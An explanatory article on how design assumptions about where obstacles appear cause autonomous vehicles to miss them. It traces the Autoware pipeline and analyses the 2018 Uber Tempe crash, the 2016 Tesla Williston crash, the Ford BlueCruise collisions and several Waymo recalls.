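# How assumptions about where obstacles appear leave autonomous vehicles and robots unprepared, and how to test for the gaps

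## How an autonomous machine decides what counts as an obstacle

The software in an autonomous vehicle or robot discards most of the sensor measurements it receives. It brakes or steers only for what its designers, or the data they trained it on, marked as an obstacle. On May 21, 2024, an empty car run by the US robotaxi company Waymo pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The poles there stood level with the road, not on a curb, according to The Robot Report. The software had detected the pole but given it a "low damage score", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a defect filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

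The automated driving system (ADS) in such a car is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The problem is easiest to study in road vehicles because investigators publish their crash findings and one complete system, Autoware, is open source, with documentation that includes its default settings.

### One object's path through the software

Three kinds of sensor can detect a person pushing a loaded handcart across a city street, 50 metres ahead of an autonomous car and nowhere near a crosswalk. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, cameras capture colour and lettering, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust, as Waymo explained in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

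The machine then filters its sensor data. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how version 2.0.0 of the software does this. It crops the lidar point cloud, removes the points it attributes to the ground, and runs two detectors in parallel. One is a neural network trained on particular kinds of object. It covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction and keeps only candidates that score at least 0.35. The other detector doesn't use categories. It deletes every point that matches a stored three-dimensional map, groups the remaining points into clusters, and keeps those that lie on mapped lanes.

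Suppose the cart causes the network to score the person at only 0.3. She drops out of the network's output and remains only as a cluster labelled UNKNOWN. By default, the lane filter in Autoware's *detected_object_validation* removes off-lane objects with that label but keeps off-lane cars, bicycles and pedestrians. It therefore removes her cluster while she waits at the roadside, although it would have kept her if she had been labelled a pedestrian.

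Classification assigns each detected object to a category from a list fixed in advance. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve categories, including UNKNOWN. A tracker then matches detections from one moment to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity from its tracking history, the record of its past positions. Path prediction estimates where the object will go. By default it relies on the lanes in the map, and without a map Autoware does not start prediction. Autoware's *map based prediction* also has a minimum-speed setting, and objects moving slower than that get no lane-based path.

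Planning is the last stage. The module described in Autoware's *Crosswalk* makes the car yield to an object whose predicted path meets an "attention area" around a marked crossing. The woman with the handcart never enters one, so another function has to respond to her. Autoware's *category others* describes one that might. It tracks pedestrians and cyclists beyond the road edge and slows the car when they seem likely to step out. It makes an exception where the map shows a guard rail, wall or fence, because it assumes nobody will cross them. The planner also receives the raw obstacle points, so the car can still stop for an object missing from the object list, provided the ground filter hasn't removed its points.

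The stored map plays a part in almost every stage. Waymo treats its map as one more input, a "prior" that lets the onboard computer concentrate on whatever is new. Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, uses the map to discard lidar data before detection begins. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the detector receives only the lidar points inside a region of interest drawn from the map, which excludes most buildings and trees.

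Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, in which a trained model goes from sensor input to driving output, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, with a model whose parts train together but still produce explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory. Autoware 2.0 has added AI planning beside its rules, but according to Autoware's *Architecture design*, the selector meant to check the candidate trajectories does not run yet. Waymo's engineers favour large models because these let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. This removes the handwritten rule, but expectations absorbed from training data remain, and they are harder to find than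 a line in a settings file.

### The design domain and the assumptions outside it

Designers state some of their expectations openly in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they built the system. The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adopts from the engineering body SAE, also includes traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then to reach a safe state, by handing control to a human or by other means.

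A design assumption is anything the design treats as true of the environment, whether it is written down, implied by the code or learned by a model. The operational design domain (ODD) includes only a few of these assumptions. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, lists the ODD of the Uber test system involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018: speeds up to 45 mph, urban and rural roads but no highways, any lighting, and most weather short of heavy rain and snow. Someone crossing a dry city street between crosswalks at night is within all of these limits, but the design made no provision for such a person.

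Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe a similar hypothetical case. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The ODD includes pedestrians, parked vehicles and straight city streets, but the specification lacks the concept of a hidden area that may contain a pedestrian. The hidden pedestrian is the triggering condition, a feature of the situation that makes the system behave hazardously although no component has broken. They propose recording such assumptions in the ODD, in a specification of required behaviour, and in a list of the competencies the vehicle needs. The York rule about leaving the ODD would not help here, because the car never leaves it.

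### Prior belief and what it does to evidence

Prior belief is how probable the system treats something as being before it weighs the current sensor evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two. In terms of odds,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the sensor reading is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In this example with invented numbers, a blurred upright shape produces a reading that is 20 times more likely if the object is a pedestrian than if it is anything else. The system's prior probability that an object is a pedestrian is 1 in 5 at a crosswalk and 1 in 1,000 elsewhere on the road.

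- At the crosswalk: odds of 1 to 4, times 20, give 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.
- Elsewhere: odds of 1 to 999, times 20, give 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

The person and the reading are identical in both cases. Only the location differs.

More evidence can overcome a low prior. Three independent readings of the same strength would multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the probability in the second case to about 89%. But consecutive frames from one sensor share many of their errors, so they provide less evidence than independent readings would. The system must also keep the earlier readings in order to combine them.

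If the designers count hitting a person as 100 times worse than a needless stop (again an invented figure), braking is the better choice at any probability above about 1%, so the vehicle should brake at 2%. But the planner can't take that 2% into account if an earlier stage passes on only the most likely label. A system can also act on a prior without calculating probabilities. For example, a rule that deletes everything off the mapped lanes has the same effect as a prior of zero for obstacles there, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

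### Why designers build such expectations in

Autonomous cars prioritize some road users over others partly because they lack the computing power to run their most demanding recognition and prediction models on everyone in real time. In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019), Refaat, Ding and colleagues replayed recorded drives in simulation, where they could run those models on every road user. They logged which road users caused the planner to act and used the log to train a ranking model. On the road, the car then spends more processing on the highest-ranked road users. *Importance Filtering with Risk Models for Complex Driving Situations* (2023) goes further and removes "unimportant" road users from the planner's input, such as those the car has already passed.

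Both methods are sensible, but both risk being circular. A ranking learned from what made a planner act will give a low rank to anything that planner wrongly ignored. The filtering method assumes that the sensors detect everyone nearby and that each road user's future path is available, and both assumptions are in doubt when an object appears where nobody expected it. Computing power on the vehicle is also still limited. Waymo's largest models are too big to run on its cars, so the company uses them to train smaller ones.

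Noisy sensors are another reason. Radar measures speed towards or away from the car well but sideways speed poorly. The filter in Autoware's *Radar faraway dynamic objects detection with radar objects* therefore treats any track with a sideways speed above 7 metres per second, about 25 km/h, as a probable false detection and deletes it. It would also delete a real car crossing at 30 km/h, leaving lidar and cameras to detect it. Autoware's developers acknowledge that too much filtering removes real objects, while too little stops the car from setting off because noise always looks like an obstacle ahead.

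That second outcome is a run of false alarms, which explain many location rules. Autoware.Auto, an earlier version of the software, deleted obstacles that lay off the map because these "often spurious detections" kept interrupting parking. *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes* describes this filter as a temporary workaround. The current crosswalk module has an option to ignore a stopped object that suddenly appears near a crossing with traffic lights, because the perception software sometimes mistakes a tree or pole for a pedestrian and the car then stops abruptly. Autoware also excludes grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags from its definition of an obstacle.

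Abrupt stops also endanger people, especially whoever is following. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not attribute these collisions to needless braking, so they show how often the cars were hit from behind but not why. Uber did, however, cite false alarms as its reason for delaying the system's emergency braking by one second.

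### Five ways an object goes unhandled

An object can drop out at any point in the chain, and where it drops out determines which repair would work.

Sensors may miss an obstacle because something blocks their view, such as a parked van hiding a child, or because the obstacle is beyond their useful range, as debris on the road can be. Designers can plan for what the sensors can't detect. Autoware, for example, maps its blind spots, and its crosswalk module can slow the car when something blocks the view of a crossing, though that precaution applies only to crosswalks.

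A filter can also discard an object as noise after the sensors register it. The radar rule for crossing objects does this, as does any rule that deletes what lies off the map. If the operator keeps the raw recordings, they will still contain the object, so this failure is fairly easy to prove afterwards.

An object that gets past the filters may not fit any category. The system then labels it "unknown" or forces it into the nearest class. Much depends on how the software treats such objects. Uber's system assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

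A system can label an object correctly and still predict the wrong path for it, or no path at all. A predictor that assumes road users follow their lanes will predict that a cyclist continues straight, even if the cyclist is about to cut across the lane. This failure is easy to miss in tests that score only detection, because the system detected the cyclist correctly.

Finally, the planner may judge the object harmless, as in the Phoenix pole crash. According to Waymo's filing, four conditions had to coincide: a pole within the road boundaries with no hard road edge mapped in front of it, the low damage score, a position in the car's intended path, and no other object nearby that the car would have avoided anyway. The blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) infers that the software had classified the pole correctly, and speculates that each object type has an "OK to hit?" attribute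 that someone had set wrongly for utility poles. Waymo left the filing's cause field unreported, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. The company updated the software and map on all 672 affected vehicles.

No sensor has broken in any of the five cases. Engineers address broken parts and inadequate designs under separate standards, a division that Nolte and colleagues also follow. ISO 26262 deals with failures of electrical and electronic parts, and ISO 21448 deals with systems whose parts all work but whose performance or specification falls short. A breakdown usually has a planned response. If one detector stops sending data, Autoware's tracker carries on with the others, and a sensor error in Uber's car would have sounded an alert and returned control to the operator. An unhandled object triggers no such response, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip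 that ended in the Tempe crash. A spare sensor with a different view can help when the other sensors missed the object. In the other four cases, its data would go through the same filters, categories, predictions and damage scores.

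## Tracing a crash to its assumptions: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The job of the one human operator on board was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

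Uber gave investigators the recorded data from the trip and a playback of the sensor readings, so the crash can serve as a model for tracing a failure to its assumptions. Working backwards from the impact, the investigator works out the last moment when braking would have avoided the collision, looks up what the software was predicting then, and finds the design decisions that produced the prediction. Each decision rests on an assumption about the road or the people on it. Changing the decision and rerunning the case shows whether that assumption mattered.

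Most of the material comes from two NTSB documents: the staff's *Vehicle Automation Report* and the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which adds the board's analysis and findings.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The timeline below follows the NTSB staff report, with the more exact speeds from the final report. The software labeled unknown objects "Other". Each classification and predicted path applied until the next one replaced it.

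| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None in response to her; plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
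| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
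| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the impact, the car had slowed slightly for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

Radar detected her from about 350 feet away, when she was about 10 feet out from the median. The lane widths in the final report imply that she then walked at roughly 1.7 metres per second, a brisk pace, nearly at right angles to the traffic. The software never predicted that she would cross, only that she would stay still or move north with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass to the right of her, the direction she was walking.

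### When braking had to start

Uber's software had two limits on how it could brake. It would not slow the car by more than 7 m/s², and it would not let the deceleration build up by more than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. At 45 mph the car covers 20.1 metres per second. Reaching full permitted braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and during that time

speed lost = ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s

distance covered = (20.1 × 1.4) − (5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6) ≈ 25.9 m.

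The car is then travelling at 15.2 m/s, and braking at a constant 7 m/s², it stops in a further 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 m. The total stopping distance is about 42 metres. At 45 mph the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about that long before impact.

At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. It had detected Herzberg three and a half seconds earlier, so late detection does not explain why the car didn't respond. The software did not predict that she would be even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, about 0.6 seconds too late for a full stop within the braking limits.

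The car could have avoided Herzberg without coming to a full stop. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side, so she was already more than halfway across the front of the car, and a moderate delay in its arrival would have let her walk clear.

Uber's limits on braking also meant that the car needed more time to stop. Tempe police determined that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. With full braking applied immediately, a car going 43 mph would stop in about 21 metres. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. This calculation ignores the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly. Braking within Uber's limits from the same moment would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to somewhere in the low to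 middle 30s.

The final report also gives 2.1 seconds as the time the car would take to stop from 44 mph with full braking. The NTSB used this separate figure to judge what an attentive driver could have done.

### Six design decisions

The NTSB describes the decisions listed here. The assumptions beside them are inferences from how each rule worked and from the reasons Uber gave.

| Design decision | What it took to be true |
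|---|---|
| The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing | People cross at crosswalks |
| A change of classification discarded the object's tracking history | The software will settle on one label early and keep it |
| Objects labelled "other" had a stationary predicted path | An object the software can't identify is not going anywhere |
| In an emergency the software held back braking for one second | Many sudden emergencies are false alarms, and the operator will handle the real ones |
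| The software did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision | The operator will already have stepped in |
| Switching on Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Uber's software and the operator can do the same job |

The software predicted an object's path by starting from a goal, meaning what an object of that category typically does. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. The software then adjusted the prediction using the object's tracking history. When it changed Herzberg's category, it stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object with no known speed or direction. This happened several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

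The goal the software assigned to a bicycle seems to have influenced its prediction more than the lost history did when braking was most urgent. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had a growing record of her positions. She moved about 1.7 metres sideways during that second, which included the deadline for braking, yet the software still predicted that she would follow the lane. This explanation is an inference, because the NTSB staff caution that prediction depended on more factors than their timeline lists. If it is correct, preserving the history might not have been enough without also changing the goal assigned to bicycles.

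In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin pointed out that the software could not have had a rule for reacting to an object on a collision course regardless of what the object was. Such a rule is one of the general remedies for unclassified objects. It needs a reliable record of the object's past movement, but the software discarded that record whenever it reclassified the object.

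The two emergency-braking rules were more restrictive together than either looks alone. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision needed more braking, or more jerk, than the limits allowed. The software then waited one second, without alerting the operator to the delay, and braked up to the limits only if that would now prevent the collision. An obstacle that was too close for the permitted braking and stayed in the car's path would be even closer a second later, so the rules allowed no emergency braking for it at all. The software could brake hard only if the situation had eased during the wait, for example because a pedestrian had kept walking.

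Volvo's City Safety system could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. According to Volvo and Uber, it was incompatible with Uber's system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to decide between competing commands. Ladkin thought that switching one system off was defensible in general. Two systems that can both brake may interact in hazardous ways, and analysing every combination is a very large job. Switching one off avoids that work, but the vehicle then handles some situations worse. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to replace City Safety's "full capabilities", rather than simply for turning it off. In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety.

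### Whether the car could recognize a jaywalker

Many people know the crash through a simpler explanation, that the car could not see jaywalkers (people who cross where traffic rules don't allow it). Transport Topics ran the headline *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

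Both articles drew on documents the NTSB released before its final report. The staff report states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) quoted the second statement. The final report repeats this wording in its account of the recorded data, so the popular version has a source in the official record.

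The NTSB contradicts it, however, in the final report's analysis, which says that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. A rule described in both reports supports this reading. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it might still predict a path for them from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. That rule would never have applied if the software could recognize pedestrians only at crosswalks.

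Detection and prediction faults need different repairs. A detector that can't recognize people away from crosswalks needs different training data or a different model. A predictor that has no goal for people crossing there needs one added, and more pedestrian images in the training set would not supply it. Both stages failed in Herzberg's case, since the software never labelled her correctly. The NTSB does not trace the wrong labels to a particular fault in the classifier and notes only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The bicycle or her position on the road may have caused the errors, but neither explanation has been established.

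### Rerunning the crash with other software

Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The company reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The newer software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision.

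The result is encouraging but provides little evidence about the effect of individual design decisions. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew in detail, and according to the NTSB staff report, the new software included changes beyond those to path prediction and emergency braking. The new version also labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian early on, so the rerun does not show how it would have performed if the labels had kept changing. Testers could isolate the effect of each assumption by restoring the old rules and changing them one at a time.

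Volvo ran simulations to test a different change, which was to leave City Safety switched on. It simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle but keeping the car's known position and speed. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. When the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

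These simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, City Safety's pedestrian function could avoid or lessen a collision only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the test vehicle was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the braking would have begun.

Track tests by the British organization Thatcham Research reduce the first of these doubts, since they used real sensors. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and at speeds up to 37 mph the car avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. This evidence supports little more than the NTSB's conclusion that the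 standard system might have prevented the Tempe crash or at least reduced its severity.

Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 after changing five of the six decisions. The NTSB lists no change to the stationary prediction for objects labelled "other". The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock, and it kept an object's past positions when the label changed. It no longer waited before emergency braking, and it would brake even if that could only reduce the severity of a collision. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the braking limit still at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 45 mph could then stop in about 32 metres, so it could start braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact, instead of 2.1, and still avoid a collision. In Tempe, the software first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane just after that point, so the faster braking would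 not have made up for the wrong prediction.

City Safety now stayed on during automated driving. Uber had resolved the technical conflict that had justified switching it off. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority when both tried to brake.

According to Uber, ending the one-second wait did not increase false alarms. But by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a car stops in a much shorter distance and needs emergency braking less often. Results from that loop can't show how many needless stops the change would have caused at 45 mph, the speed in Tempe.

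### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It said her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that it was streaming a television show. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

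The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood near the edge of the road with a bicycle, in dark clothing and under the same lighting. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The slow approach made her easier to see than in real driving, but the test shows that a person there could be seen in the dark.

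The board listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails, as contributing causes. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Although Arizona law required her to give way to traffic, it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, so the car still needed to respond.

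These findings are compatible with tracing the crash to the software's assumptions, because one of those assumptions was that the operator would be attentive. Uber's emergency rules left hard braking to her, though the company had reason to doubt that she would always be ready. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had reviewed video from inside its cars and found 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Yet supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed such video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of this operator, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

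About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A simpler tablet display had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague who might have noticed Herzberg or the phone. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

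At the time of the crash, Uber's automated driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations covered the safety manager's duties but had no experience in them. An organization like this can have all the information it needs but nobody responsible for comparing what operators see on the road with the assumptions built into the software.

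### Whether anyone could have seen the gap beforehand

All of this could be hindsight. An investigator who starts from a crash will always find some rule that led to it. Most of the rules here had a reason, and the NTSB accepts that software under development will contain errors. The ten-year crash history for that stretch of Mill Avenue listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

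Uber's operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they had encountered jaywalking pedestrians in autonomous mode before the crash. The final report describes these encounters as routine in one place and occasional in another, so their frequency is unclear. Uber's training also covered them. In the second week, trainees drove on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians and learned to scan for people crossing both at crosswalks and elsewhere. Uber was therefore training its operators to watch for jaywalking pedestrians even though its software was not designed to account for them.

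There was also reason to expect pedestrians to cross there. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that nationally over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 percent happen in the dark. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

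The 50,000 passes do not support the objection. They gave Uber many opportunities to record how people used the road, and the lack of an earlier fatal crash on the route does not prove that the software could handle a midblock crossing.

The objection is stronger when applied to the loss of tracking history. There is direct evidence that Uber knew about jaywalkers, but none that its engineers had seen the label on one object change repeatedly and the predicted path fail as a result. Ladkin argues that a decent hazard identification process would have caught this fault as well as the problem with the categories. He wrote after the crash and relied on a news article about it, so hindsight may have made him more confident. Still, the check he has in mind doesn't require knowledge of the crash. A reviewer with a description of the tracking software could have asked what happens to an object's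 predicted path when its label changes, and then tested the answer with a person pushing a bicycle.

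## Locating the faulty assumption: objects in unexpected places, shapes and positions

The Tempe investigators had the car's recorded data and every label the software had assigned. Most failures leave much less evidence. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a short form with NHTSA that has separate fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy. In all four robotaxi recalls discussed here, the company entered "NR", for not reported, in the cause field. An outsider has to infer the faulty assumption from the defect description, which isn't always possible.

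Investigators check each stage of the system in order, from sensor to brakes. They look for the faulty assumption in the first stage whose output doesn't match what was on the road.

The fix also needs checking, because it may only add an exception for one more kind of case while the software still depends on the assumption. Testing with an object that breaks the same assumption but doesn't fit the description in the filing can show whether that dependence remains.

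### Filtering: the crossing truck at Williston

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, which steered to keep the car in its lane and controlled its speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Unlike a robotaxi's software, Autopilot left the driver responsible for watching the road.

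According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react. Neither he nor the car braked. The car's log contained no sign that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The log also didn't record whether the radar received an echo from the trailer that the software then discarded, and the recovered camera images came from an earlier event. The argument that the software filtered out the trailer therefore relies on how Tesla and its suppliers had designed the system.

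Tesla's emergency braking activated only when its camera and radar agreed. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera's processor relied on a large set of images of vehicle rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. When cruise control was on, the system could also brake for an object the camera couldn't classify, but only if the radar detected it too.

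The focus on same-direction traffic follows partly from what a radar measures, which is how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. For an object straight ahead,

closing speed = car's speed − object's speed in the car's direction.

If the Tesla is traveling at 74 mph and a truck ahead of it is moving in the same direction at 60 mph, the closing speed is 14 mph, and the truck is easy to recognize as traffic. A truck crossing at a right angle has no speed in the car's direction, so its closing speed is 74 mph, the same as that of a road sign or a bridge. A filter that discards echoes from stationary objects to keep the car from braking for signs and bridges can also discard the truck's echo.

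In a project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007, engineers validated automatic braking for collisions with a vehicle ahead. They also tried to make it work for other kinds of crash, but no version responded reliably to a vehicle crossing the road or turning left across the car's path, to an oncoming vehicle, or to a pole or tree. A crossing vehicle was in view so briefly that the system usually recognized it very late or not at all. The engineers also struggled to make the brakes respond in such cases without causing more false alarms.

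After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their automatic braking systems. None reported designing them to handle crossing collisions, up to and including model year 2016. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided a crash in most rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a dummy car crossing or turning in front of it. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect because the system had performed as designed.

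The NTSB also concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", but it criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual restricted the lane-keeping function to highways with entry and exit ramps, where the assumption holds because there is normally no crossing traffic. The software did not enforce this restriction. It treated the road at Williston as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there, although trucks could turn across it. The board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation together as the probable cause.

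Tesla then shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and made the software disable lane-keeping after three warnings. The changes the NTSB lists all concern the driver, so they left the assumption about crossing traffic in place. In a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a semitrailer and the Tesla's driver died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

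### What has changed in driver assistance since

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires emergency braking on new light vehicles in the US to respond to an imminent crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. The rule adds pedestrians, whom older rear-end systems did not have to detect, but a truck crossing the road fits neither category. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation was preparing a proposal to give them two more years, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

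Some recent cars still ignore stationary objects by design. At 62 mph or more, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to any stationary object its sensors detect, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford chose this rule because the sensors might falsely detect objects at long range. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, uses the same cruise control.

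In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Both were travelling at over 70 mph, and three people in the other vehicles died. The NTSB (2026) found no record that either the drivers or the system braked or steered just before impact. NHTSA concluded that the limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors. The agency also identified 2,004 reports of incidents that involved Ford's driver-assistance systems but no crash, including repeated complaints that cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead.

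Ford's explicit rule is based on the assumption that a stationary object detected at high speed is more likely to be a sensor error than a stopped car. This may be correct for most detections. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 2.4 times as much distance to brake from 70 mph as from 45 mph. The rule therefore prevents an early response at the speeds where the car most needs one.

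According to ArcaMax, Ford maintains that investigators did not find the functionality of its emergency braking or intelligent adaptive cruise control to be a factor in either crash. A system can work as designed and still miss a stopped car because of a rule like this one. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the NTSB found even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that partial automation relies on the driver to detect hazards, and the board concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the system.

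### Prediction: a pickup towed backwards and a bus that bends

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

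Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) places the fault in prediction, stating that the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". This implies that the software had detected the towed pickup. In a separate account, Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

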